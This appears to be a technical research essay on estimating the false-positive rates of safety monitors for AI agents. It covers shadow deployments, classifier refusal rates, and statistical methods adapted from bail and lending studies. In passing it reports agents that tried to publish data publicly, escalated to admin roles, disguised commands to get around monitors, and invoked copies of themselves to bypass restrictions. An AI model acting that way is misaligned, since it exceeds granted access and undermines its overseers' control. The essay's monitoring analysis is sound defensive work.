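Anthropic tested a chatbot monitor in a shadow deployment. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and stop the model's answer when they find it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes running a new version in shadow on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The new version flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% an earlier paper reported for the first system.

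The flag rate includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is only an upper bound on the false-positive rate, which could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", which treats every flag as a false alarm.

The comparison with 0.38% also exaggerates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues list a production refusal rate of 0.073% for the last-generation system they tested. The new version's rate is 32% lower than that, while Anthropic's announcement gives a reduction of 87%. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run.

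Their results also show why it is worth testing on live traffic, where two systems that looked equally strict on stored conversations refused queries at different rates. The researchers set both the last-generation system and one of the intermediate designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the newer one's 0.038%.

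To turn a flag rate into a false-positive rate, the operator has to label a sample of the flags. The number of labels needed for a margin of error *d* on the wrong-block share *p*, at 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

The estimate needs the most labeled flags when *p* = 0.5, where a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 96. How long it takes to collect them depends on how often the monitor flags something.

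| Flag rate | Actions needed for 96 flags | Actions needed for 384 flags (±5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 1,100 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| 0.4% | 24,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.05% | 192,000 | 768,000 |

Suppose a monitor reviews 24,000 actions without blocking any and flags 96 (0.4%). Of those, 67 turn out to be benign and 29 harmful. It misses another 5 harmful actions. The wrong-block share is 67 out of 96 flags, or 70%, give or take 9 points. The false-positive rate is 67 out of 23,966 benign actions, or 0.28%, with a 95% interval of 0.22% to 0.36%. The miss rate is 5 out of 34 harmful actions, or 15%. Both error rates can be calculated because the flagged actions ran and their outcomes are known. A blocking monitor's log would have given only a wide range for each.

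Clustering widens these intervals too. If the flags came in groups of four, the margin on the wrong-block share would double, and reducing it to 10 points again would take 384 flags.

Unnoticed harm affects this estimate more than it affected the worst-case cap, which barely changed when some allowed actions turned out to be harmful. If 10 of the 67 apparently benign flags were uploads that exposed a password, the false-positive rate would fall from 0.28% to 0.24%. Reviewers therefore need to examine flagged actions closely even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. They still have to read the sessions to judge whether the user permitted each action, and they will make some errors.

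### How a denial changes what comes next

A shadow run measures the monitor on the actions agents propose when nothing is blocked. Once the monitor starts blocking, agents react to the blocks, so the monitor has to judge different actions.

A shadow run, in which the monitor flags actions but doesn't block them, can overstate or understate the number of wrong blocks. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a push to the company's own repository. In shadow mode the push goes through, and the monitor may flag the next nine pushes in the session as well. If it had blocked the first push, the user might have explicitly permitted pushing, and the other nine would have passed. The shadow run would then overstate the number of wrong blocks. But if the agent had responded to the block by trying four variants of the same push, and the monitor had blocked each one, the shadow run would understate the number,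 because an agent whose first push succeeds has no reason to retry.

The wording of a denial alone can change how many calls a monitor blocks. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested the same rule-based guard with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. With denials that said only that the call had not gone through, the guard blocked 983 calls. With denials that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, it blocked 719. Much of the difference came from retries. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions with the bare denials, and 144 blocked calls for 104 distinct actions with the hints. Stronger agents may retry less. A shadow run could not have predicted either total, because agents in shadow mode receive no denials.

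A denial can also lead an agent to get the authorization it lacked. In the same experiment, agents sometimes met the missing requirement, for example by asking the customer to confirm, and then repeated the call successfully. They did this for 48 denied actions when they received hints and for 34 when they did not. In a shadow run, the first call would have gone through without confirmation, and the agent would not have made the benign second call.

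Blocking can even help an agent finish its task. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a guard that blocked a web agent's rule-breaking actions and made the agent try again. The share of tasks that the agent completed within the rules rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. If the guard had only recorded its verdicts, the share would have stayed at about 10%.

Engineers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares tests on recorded traffic with tests in a simulator that responds to the car. In the recordings, other vehicles follow their original paths whatever the tested car does. A small deviation that doesn't matter in a four-second recording can make the car miss a green light and fall further off course over several minutes. The recorded tests also score defensive driving too highly. Shadow runs probably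 favor strict monitors in the same way, because a wrong flag that blocks nothing never disrupts a task.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, formalize how an intervention affects the rest of an agent's run. It can change both the number of decision points and the history on record at each later one, which includes earlier interventions. Recorded runs can show where someone might have intervened, but they can't by themselves show the effect of doing so. An evaluator also generally can't add up the effects of single interventions to get the effect of a policy, because each effect depends on which interventions follow. Measuring the effect requires some real interventions, which Sawarni and colleagues assign at random during the run.

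### What a replay gets right

A shadow log is still accurate up to the monitor's first flag in each session, because a blocking monitor would not have interfered before then. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, for example, blocking had no detectable effect on the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. This measure could hardly have shown an effect, because an agent discovered the blocking only when its first forbidden call failed, and by then the run already counted toward that share.

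If a monitor ends the run at its first flag, an evaluator can accurately reproduce its effect from the logs of a shadow run, in which the monitor flags actions but doesn't block them. The evaluator cuts each session off at the first flag and ignores the rest, since a live monitor would have prevented it. Suppose a shadow run covers 1,000 sessions of 50 reviewed actions each. The monitor flags 200 actions across 80 sessions, and 140 of those actions are benign. In those 80 sessions, the first flag comes at the 20th action on average, and 60 of the 80 first flags are on benign actions.

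| | All flags | First flag in each session |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 200 | 80 |
| Flags on benign actions | 140 | 60 |
| Actions counted | 50,000 | 47,600 |
| False-positive rate | 0.28% | 0.13% |

The run-ending monitor's false-positive rate would be 0.13%, less than half the rate you get by counting every flag. Users wouldn't necessarily mind it less, because each of the 60 wrong blocks would end a session.

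Claude Code's monitor denies an action and lets the agent continue. For monitors like this, the replay is accurate only up to the first denial. The evaluator can still conclude that the first block would be wrong in 60 of the 1,000 sessions, or 6%. The other 120 flags come from sessions that a live monitor would already have changed. Some of those flags would not have occurred, and the denied agents would have proposed new actions that the log doesn't contain. SELinux administrators see the same effect when a program in permissive mode continues after its first forbidden access and triggers warnings that it would not have triggered under enforcement.

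Some guards can't be replayed on logged sessions, even up to a first flag. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) describes one that removes risky tools from the agent's list before the agent chooses an action. Logs from sessions with the full list can't show what the agent would have chosen from the shorter one.

The evaluator can also rerun each task without the monitor. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* did this for its run-ending monitor, which had stopped 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of them wrong and 86 right, so 46% of the stops would have blocked a correct answer. The agent failed 70% of all tasks, so stopping 186 at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers, more than the monitor caught. An agent's results vary from run to run, so replaying the original run gives better evidence where possible.

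### Where the flagged actions can run

In the example of 24,000 actions, a shadow monitor would have stopped none of the 29 harmful actions it flagged, and the harm might be permanent. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped both actions. In a shadow run, both would have gone ahead unless someone else intervened.

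Limiting a shadow run to sessions in which a person approves each action adds little protection, because approval stops few dangerous commands. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of them, and at that rate users would stop about 4 of the 29. Many sessions that appear to require approval also have exceptions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command.

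Data from real use also give no reason to think that approval prompts can replace a working monitor during a test. Anthropic graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are not typical, however, and users of the two modes may do different work.

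Human approval also leaves some outcomes unobserved. If users refuse 10 of the 96 flagged actions, those 10 never run, and the range for the wrong-block share widens by about 10 percentage points. Refusals change what the agent does next, so if the monitor will later replace the approval prompts, the shadow run has measured it in sessions that differ from those it will then monitor.

Sandboxed work is much safer because the sandbox limits what a harmful action can reach. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containment than into any other way of limiting the damage agents can do, but it also reports that many of its most surprising security failures occurred there. The main drawback for the estimate is that sandboxes exclude many of the actions monitors tend to flag, such as uploads and pushes to shared repositories. A false-positive rate measured in sandboxed sessions therefore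 applies to local commands and may be far too low for other actions.

The third setting is sessions whose users have already turned the prompts off, such as the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that started with permission checks bypassed. A shadow monitor doesn't reduce these users' protection, since the same actions would have run without it. The sessions also resemble live use of the monitor up to the first flag, because nobody else steps in. However, the sessions run on real machines with real credentials. The people who choose this mode may also have unusual projects or habits, so their false-positive rate may not hold for other users.

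Such a run adds no risk only if the alternative is to have no monitor at all. An operator who already has good evidence that the monitor works could let it block instead, so for them the run adds the risk of harmful actions that blocking would have prevented. This is a strong reason to keep the run short and stop once enough flags have labels.

An operator can reduce the harm by letting the monitor block the worst categories of action, such as sending passwords to an outside service, and running it in shadow for the rest. The outcomes of the blocked actions are then unknown, so they need worst-case bounds. An operator can also run a new version in shadow behind an old one that still blocks. The old version keeps protecting users, and outcomes are missing only for the actions it stops. The operator can observe the outcomes of actions that only the new version flags, but learns nothing more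 about actions that both versions would block. This is usually the better choice for a company that already has a monitor in place.

### Watching after the fact

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents without blocking them. When it described the system, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The monitor reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI has found agents disguising commands to get around monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

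Because this monitor doesn't stop actions, reviewers can see what a flagged action led to. They may also be able to limit further damage, but 30 minutes is too late to recall an upload. The monitor's false-positive rate would not apply to a version that blocks, because this monitor uses information about what happened after each action, while a blocking monitor has to decide before the action runs.

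An operator with records of this kind can do a shadow run retrospectively. For each action, the operator gives the monitor only the part of the session from before the action ran, then compares the verdict with the recorded outcome. This adds no risk, because the actions have already run. It works only if the records contain everything the monitor would have checked at the time. For example, Auto mode now looks up whether the destination of a push is public or private, and whether a destructive Git command would discard uncommitted work. If those facts weren't saved, the replayed monitor has less information than the live one would have had, and it may flag actions that the live one would have allowed.

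## Comparing strict and lenient decision makers

Comparing two monitors that differ in strictness can provide some of the evidence that a shadow deployment would, while both monitors continue to block actions. When the lenient monitor allows an action that the stricter one would have blocked, the outcome shows whether blocking it would have been right. The idea comes from research on bail judges. A decision maker's leniency is the share of cases it lets through.

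### The contraction algorithm

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which starts with the cases that the most lenient decision maker released and removes cases until only as many remain as a stricter rule would release. This avoids having to guess any missing outcomes.

1. Find the most lenient decision maker and take all *N* cases it reviewed.
2. Keep the *R* cases it released, because those have outcomes.
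3. Rank them from riskiest to safest by the candidate's risk score.
4. Choose the leniency *r* at which to test the candidate. At that leniency it would let *rN* cases through, so remove the *R* − *rN* riskiest.
5. Count the failures among the remaining cases and divide by *N*.

Suppose the most lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 fail to return to court. To test an algorithm that would release 80%, the evaluator removes the 100 released defendants the algorithm scores as riskiest. If 40 of those 100 failed to return, the remaining 95 failures are 9.5% of the 1,000 cases. The evaluator can compare that with the same rate for a judge who releases 80%.

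Step 5 counts misses, but we can also count false alarms among the removed cases. The other 60 of the 100 removed defendants came back to court, so jailing them would have been a mistake.

The comparison depends on three assumptions. Cases must reach the decision makers as if at random, or the lenient judge might have had easier defendants. The lenient judge must have handled enough cases, because every outcome in the calculation comes from those cases. The algorithm must also agree with the lenient judge's decisions to jail, because the calculation treats the 100 defendants whom that judge jailed as jailed by the algorithm too. If the algorithm would have released some of them, the 9.5% figure describes a mixture of the judge and the algorithm.

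### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. Using records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, they trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges are supposed to consider.

Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day. The researchers therefore compared judges only within the same courthouse, year, month and day of the week. They used the 577 such groups with at least five judges, which averaged 909 cases and 12.9 judges each. They then sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The release rates of the other fifths were 6.6 to 22.3 percentage points lower.

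The researchers started with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges, simulated jailing more of them in order of predicted risk, and compared the outcomes with the stricter judges' actual results.

| | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, matching the judges' results | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, matching the judges' jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

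The algorithm needed only 48.2% as many extra jailings to prevent the same number of failures, or could prevent 75.8% more failures with the same number of extra jailings. The stricter judges often passed over the riskiest remaining defendants when they jailed more people. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all its extra jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

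Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at noticing things the records leave out, such as a defendant's demeanor, because the algorithm would then get credit for the judges' skill. If the lenient judges had this skill, the people they released should have been safer than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm only on the lenient judges' releases, and it closely predicted failures among the stricter judges' releases, which is evidence against a difference in skill. Individual judges were also more lenient at some times and places than at others, and when they were lenient, their releases went no better or worse than the records predicted.

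These checks use only released defendants. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to infer the jailed defendants' missing outcomes from those of similar released defendants. They estimated that the algorithm would produce 24.7% fewer failures to appear at the same release rate. When they then assumed that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear, 58.3% of that reduction remained.

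### Contraction applied to a monitor

Suppose an operator randomly assigns 10,000 actions to a lenient version of its monitor, which blocks 20. Of the 9,980 that run, 9,950 prove benign and 30 harmful. The operator wants to estimate the false-positive rate of a stricter version that would block 50 actions in 10,000. It scores the 9,980 actions with the stricter version and removes the 30 riskiest, of which 12 were harmful and 18 benign.

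The stricter version would therefore have wrongly blocked at least 18 actions. Nobody knows whether the 20 actions that the lenient version blocked were harmful. The stricter version's false-positive rate is 0.18% (18/9,950) if all 20 were harmful and 0.38% (38/9,970) if all were benign. If the stricter version had handled these actions alone, the worst-case bounds from its log would have been 0% to 0.50%.

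The operator can repeat the calculation for other levels of strictness.

| Actions blocked | Benign actions among the extra blocks | Harmful actions still allowed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (lenient version) | none | 30 | 0% to 0.20% |
| 30 | 3 of 10 | 23 | 0.03% to 0.23% |
| 50 | 18 of 30 | 18 | 0.18% to 0.38% |
| 100 | 64 of 80 | 14 | 0.64% to 0.84% |

Every range is 0.20 points wide because the same 20 outcomes are missing from each. The differences between the rows don't depend on those outcomes. Blocking 100 actions instead of 50 would add 46 wrong blocks and stop only 4 more harmful actions. That is probably enough for an operator to reject the strictest setting without labeling any blocked actions.

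Sampling error widens the ranges. With only 18 known false alarms, the 0.18% could be as low as 0.11%, and the 0.38% could be as high as 0.52%.

Two of the assumptions are easier to satisfy with software than with judges. The stricter version can score the same actions as the lenient version, so random assignment is needed mainly to make those 10,000 actions representative of other traffic. The operator can also run the stricter version on the 20 blocked actions to check whether it would block them too. If the stricter version would allow 5 of them, at most 15 of its blocks have unknown outcomes, and the top of the range falls to 0.33%.

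As with a shadow run, the calculation is accurate only up to the stricter version's first extra block in each session.

### Actions that even the lenient version blocks

Contraction can only remove cases from a group with recorded outcomes, so it can't show how many of the lenient version's 20 blocks were correct. Those blocks may include the monitor's most persistent mistakes. For example, if every version mistakes the company's own repository for an outside one, they all block the push, and comparing them never reveals the error.

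An operator might assume that the 20 actions were at least as likely to be harmful as the 30 that only the stricter version would stop, 40% of which were harmful. At least 8 of the 20 would then be harmful and at most 12 benign, which lowers the top of the range from 0.38% to 0.30%. The assumption is reasonable if the lenient version blocks only the clearest dangers, but not if many of its blocks come from a single misunderstanding, like the one about the repository.

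*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in the missing outcome as a bad one when experts consistently refuse the same kind of case, on the assumption that their agreement reflects expertise. In the example, all 20 blocks would count as correct and the false-positive rate would be 0.18%. That assumption is hard to justify for two versions of one monitor, which probably share training data and instructions, so they can easily make the same mistake. Agreement between a monitor and an experienced engineer would be better evidence that a block was correct.

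### Finding differences in strictness

The cleanest way to get a strict and a lenient decision maker is to assign the monitor's threshold at random. Each new session gets one of two thresholds, and neither the agent nor the user knows which. The lenient threshold allows extra harm. In the example, 12 harmful actions ran that the strict threshold would have stopped. An operator can limit this harm by keeping the strictest rules, such as those against uploading passwords, at both thresholds, but then the sessions provide no evidence about those rules. Releasing a random sample of blocked actions, by contrast, can provide evidence about any kind of block.

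Successive versions of a monitor can differ in strictness, and comparing them adds no risk because the actions have already run. However, a company often changes its agent and its monitor at about the same time. If blocks fall after an update, the monitor may be more lenient or the agent may be proposing safer actions. Running both versions of the monitor on the same stored inputs separates the two explanations. A gradual rollout also helps if the company chooses at random which users get the update first, since both versions then receive similar traffic at the same time.

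A newer version of a monitor may also be stricter about some actions and more lenient about others. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. When a new version allows some actions that the old one blocked, an evaluator can see their outcomes for the first time.

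People who approve actions in shifts also differ in leniency. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to studies of this kind, explains that shift rotations can assign actions to reviewers nearly at random, even if nobody planned it. An evaluator should still compare reviewers only within the same shift, because scheduled overnight jobs may be riskier than daytime coding. The bail study similarly compared judges only within the same courthouse and weekday.

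When there are many reviewers, each one's measured leniency is noisy. Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 500 actions and would all approve 97% in the long run. By luck alone, the one who looks most lenient would have approved about 98.4%, partly because that reviewer happened to get safer actions. Contraction would then start from an unrepresentative set of cases. *Leniency Designs* recommends the UJIVE estimator, which avoids this kind of bias by excluding each case from the calculation of the leniency applied to it.

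A single monitor can act as both the strict and the lenient decision maker if its verdicts on the same action vary from run to run, as Cursor's did in some cases. In live use, whether the monitor blocks such an action depends on chance.

Suppose rerunning a monitor on stored inputs shows that it blocks each of 100 logged actions about 40% of the time. In live use it blocked 40 of them and let 60 run, and 45 of those 60 (75%) proved benign. Only chance determined which actions were blocked, so the blocked actions should be benign at about the same rate, and about 30 of the 40 blocks were probably wrong. Estimating wrong blocks this way causes no additional harm, because the monitor was already making these random choices.

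The reruns have to use the same model, instructions and input as the live check, and there should be many of them. After only ten reruns, an action that the monitor blocks 20% of the time can look the same as one it blocks 60% of the time. The second kind is more likely to be blocked in the live check and may also be more dangerous, so judging blocked actions by the released ones would make them look too safe. Even with perfect estimates of how often the monitor blocks each action, the method works only for borderline actions. If the monitor blocks an action in every run, the action is never released and its outcome is never observed.

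### When users choose the decision maker

Among flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It did not randomly assign sessions to the two modes. Serious harm meant at least 7 out of 10 on the severity scale, the level of deleting rows from a production database.

The users chose their own mode. Developers who work on production systems may prefer to approve each command themselves, in which case their sessions would contain more serious harm even if both safeguards worked equally well. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if people choose auto mode for long tasks with more opportunities for damage.

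The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose 24 of every 10,000 sessions in each mode involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. The gap held at every level of severity, but it would in this example too if the harm were equally severe in both modes.

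The comparison counts only harmful actions that ran, so it provides no evidence about false positives. A monitor that also blocked thousands of benign actions would get the same score.

### Comparing two systems when neither error rate is known

If Anthropic had assigned the two modes at random, it could have compared their false alarms without knowing the outcome of a single blocked action. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proved that this works for any two decision systems that receive cases at random. Both groups of cases contain the same share of benign ones, apart from sampling error. Every benign case either goes through or gets blocked, so if fewer go through in one group, that system must have blocked more of them:

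extra wrong blocks by system B = benign cases that ran under A − benign cases that ran under B.

Suppose the lenient and strict versions from the earlier example each get 10,000 actions at random. The lenient version lets 9,950 benign actions run. The strict version blocks 50 actions and allows 18 harmful ones, so it lets 9,932 benign actions run. Since random assignment gives both versions about the same number of benign actions, the strict one must have wrongly blocked about 18 more. Its false-positive rate is therefore about 0.18 percentage points higher, although either rate could still lie anywhere in a wide range.

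D'Amour shows that evaluators can make the same comparison using how many cases each system accepts and how many of those go wrong, which many evaluators already record. In the example, the strict version accepts 30 fewer actions and has 12 fewer failures, so it wrongly blocks 18 more actions. Preventing the 12 harmful actions is worth the 18 wrong blocks if one harmful action does more than one and a half times as much harm as one wrong block. This is clearly true when the harmful action deletes a database and the wrong block causes a single retry.

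The live comparison is much less precise than contraction. Two random groups of 10,000 actions differ by chance, so the 95% margin on the 18 extra wrong blocks is about 21 either way. When the operator instead runs the strict version on the lenient version's cases, the margin is about 8. Operators should use stored inputs to compare two versions of a monitor, and keep the live comparison for decision makers that nobody can rerun, such as users approving their own agents' commands.

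Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to such a system. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released before trial. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk-scoring formula's recommendation. In interim data from 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Seeing it also made no significant difference to false positives, which here are cases where the judge required cash from someone who would not have gone on to miss court or commit a crime.

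The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the formula alone had made the decisions, which it never did. They could give only a range, because nobody observed the outcome when a judge required cash and the formula would not have. There were 89 such cases among the 943 that judges decided without the formula. In another 195, the formula would have required cash but the judge did not, and those outcomes were recorded. The ranges were narrow enough to show that the formula would have produced substantially more false positives than the judges.

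For a third monitor that has never run live, two live versions can narrow the range more than the most lenient one alone. D'Amour explains that with human decision makers, part of this advantage is lost because nobody can tell which cases both would have released. With monitors, the operator can find out by running both versions on every stored input. If each version blocks some actions that the other allows, only the actions that both block have no outcomes in either group.

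The proof requires that a system affects the outcome only through its decision, and that one decision doesn't change other cases. Monitors can break both conditions. If one version explains its denials better, its agents will propose different actions afterwards, and the two groups' shares of benign actions may then differ. To avoid this, an operator can assign a version to each session, run both versions silently on every action, and count only up to and including the first action that either would block, since the assignment can't have changed anything the agent did until that point.

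### Extrapolating to a monitor that blocks nothing

To get a false-positive rate rather than a difference between two rates, an evaluator needs to know how many of all the proposed actions were harmful. If that share is *H*, then

false-positive rate = 1 − (share of actions that were benign and ran) / (1 − *H*).

If a monitor blocked nothing, we could observe *H* directly. Economists have tried to use the records of several stricter decision makers to estimate what one that blocked nothing would find.

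Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, imagined a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If that judge gets cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people released is close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists in New York, so they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extrapolated to a release rate of 100%. They did this separately for white and Black defendants and concluded that 62% of the gap in release rates was due to discrimination.

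The method works even if a strict judge releases some defendants whom a more lenient judge would jail. But *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) explains that when no judge releases everyone, the answer depends on choosing a curve that is accurate near full release. It helps that some New York judges release 85% or more of their defendants.

A monitor that allows 99% of actions still blocks the ones it scores as most dangerous, so it may be further from allowing every action than it seems. Suppose an operator randomly assigns 100,000 actions to each of three versions of the monitor.

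| Version | Block rate | Harmful share of the actions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3% | 0.10% |
| Middle | 2% | 0.20% |
| Lenient | 1% | 0.30% |

A straight line through these points reaches 0.40% at a block rate of zero. If *H* is 0.40%, the lenient version's false-positive rate would be 0.90%. Sampling error is only about 0.05 percentage points either way.

The straight line implies that about 10% of the lenient version's blocks are correct, the same share as among the extra actions that the stricter versions block. If the monitor ranks risk at all well, the share should be higher among the lenient version's blocks. If half of them were correct, *H* would be 0.80% and the false-positive rate 0.50%. A curve with these values fits the three versions as well as the straight line does, so more data from those versions wouldn't show which is right.

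Statisticians call assignment to a decision maker an instrumental variable because it changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) lists three conditions. The decision makers must decide differently, assignment must be unrelated to anything unrecorded that affects the outcome, and assignment must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. Random thresholds can meet all three.

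These conditions are not enough to pin down *H*. An exact answer also requires that whatever makes a case dangerous, beyond what the records show, has no bearing on how much the decision makers disagree about it. With two decision makers and no recorded characteristics, the formula is then

*H* = difference in harmful actions that ran / difference in actions that ran.

For the lenient and strict versions in the earlier example, the formula gives (30 − 18)/(9,980 − 9,950), or 40%, as the share of all actions that were harmful. That can't be right, because we know from the lenient version's log that at most 50 of the 10,000 actions were harmful. The 40% is the share of harmful actions among the 30 that the two versions disagreed about. Those 30 are far from typical of all 10,000, because a monitor selects actions that look dangerous.

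Chen and colleagues consider the extra assumption too strong and derive bounds for cases where it doesn't hold. In the example, the lenient version's log bounds *H* between 0.3% and 0.5%, while the strict version's log bounds it between 0.18% and 0.68%. Combining the two logs still gives 0.3% to 0.5%, because the 20 actions that both versions block have no outcomes in either log.

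## Predicting the missing outcomes from recorded cases

Comparing versions of a monitor provides no outcomes for actions that every version blocks. An operator can still use records of similar actions that ran to predict what the blocked actions would have done. This is safe because it doesn't require running any more actions. The accuracy of the predictions depends on assumptions that the operator can't confirm from the log.

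### Fitting an outcome model

An outcome model estimates how likely an action is to be benign from its recorded characteristics, such as the type of command and who owns the target. The operator fits the model on allowed actions, applies it to each blocked action, and averages the results:

wrong-block share ≈ (1/*B*) Σ *m*(*x*).

*B* is the number of blocked actions, *x* stands for an action's recorded characteristics, and *m*(*x*) is the estimated share of allowed actions with those characteristics that were benign. The sum runs over the blocked actions.

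The simplest outcome model is a table of averages. Suppose the earlier monitor, which blocked 4,000 of a million actions, allowed 995,000 benign ones. For each kind of blocked action, the operator finds allowed actions with the same recorded characteristics.

| Kind of action | Blocked | Similar actions allowed | Harmful among those allowed | Predicted benign among the blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
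| Pushes to a repository | 2,400 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 2,160 |
| Deletions | 1,200 | 500 | 150 (30%) | 840 |
| Uploads and uses of credentials | 400 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 200 |

The model predicts that 3,200 of the 4,000 blocked actions, or 80%, were benign. The false-positive rate would then be 3,200/998,200, or 0.32%.

With dozens of characteristics, few allowed actions match a blocked one exactly, so the operator has to fit a statistical model that may be wrong. A doubly robust estimate corrects it with a second model, which estimates *e*(*x*), the chance that the monitor blocks an action with characteristics *x*:

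wrong-block share ≈ (1/*B*) [ Σ *m*(*x*) + Σ (*e*(*x*) / (1 − *e*(*x*))) × (*G* − *m*(*x*)) ].

The first sum again covers the blocked actions. The second adds up the outcome model's errors on the allowed actions, with more weight on those that resemble blocked ones. For each allowed action, *G* is 1 if the action was benign and 0 if it was harmful.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly put the benign share of pushes at 95%. It would then predict 2,280 benign pushes among the 2,400 the monitor blocked and 950 among the 1,000 it allowed. Only 900 of the allowed pushes were benign, so the prediction for them was 50 too high. Each allowed push gets a weight of 2.4, the ratio of blocked to allowed pushes, so the correction is 2.4 × (−50), or −120. This brings the prediction for the blocked pushes back to 2,160. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't matter.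 The estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. Rambachan and colleagues build their estimators on the same correction.

### Two assumptions that conflict

Even a doubly robust estimate needs two assumptions. The first is that there is no unobserved confounding: among actions with the same recorded characteristics, the blocked ones would have been harmful as often as the allowed ones were. In symbols,

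Pr(benign | blocked, *x*) = Pr(benign | allowed, *x*).

This fails, for example, if the monitor blocked a push because the user had written "leave the release branch alone", but the outcome model uses only the command. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness if an operator replaces its random human sample with the outcomes of allowed actions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested several such estimators on housing data in which expensive houses were more likely to have a recorded price, and none remained valid.

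The second assumption, called overlap, is that the monitor sometimes allowed actions like the ones it blocked:

Pr(allowed | *x*) > 0 for every *x* found among the blocked actions.

A fixed threshold breaks this assumption. Suppose a monitor gives each action a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks everything that scores 0.8 or more. Of the actions scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, 5% were harmful, as were 10% of those scoring between 0.7 and 0.8. No action scoring 0.8 or more ran, so the operator has to extrapolate from these rates to the blocked actions.

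If harm keeps rising by five percentage points per band, 15% and 20% of the actions in the top two bands would be harmful. If it keeps doubling, 20% and 40% would be. A model built from decision trees would predict 10% for both bands, the same as the last recorded band, because trees can't extrapolate beyond the values they have seen, as *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out. If the blocked actions are split evenly between the top two bands, the three models give wrong-block shares of 82.5%, 70% and 90%. All three fit the recorded outcomes equally well. The doubly robust correction doesn't help, because no allowed action had any chance of being blocked, so each gets a weight of zero.

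An operator can satisfy either assumption, but usually not both. If the outcome model uses everything the monitor saw, there is no unobserved confounding. But a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same input never allows an action whose input matches that of a blocked one. Leaving out some of the information, such as the risk score, creates matches, as in the table of pushes and deletions, but the omitted information becomes an unobserved confounder. Both assumptions can hold only for borderline actions on which the monitor's verdicts vary by chance.

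### Reject inference in lending

Lenders have long tried to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) divides the methods into three groups. Augmentation adds rejected applicants to the data with guessed outcomes. Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. Extrapolation fits a model to accepted applicants and applies it to rejected ones.

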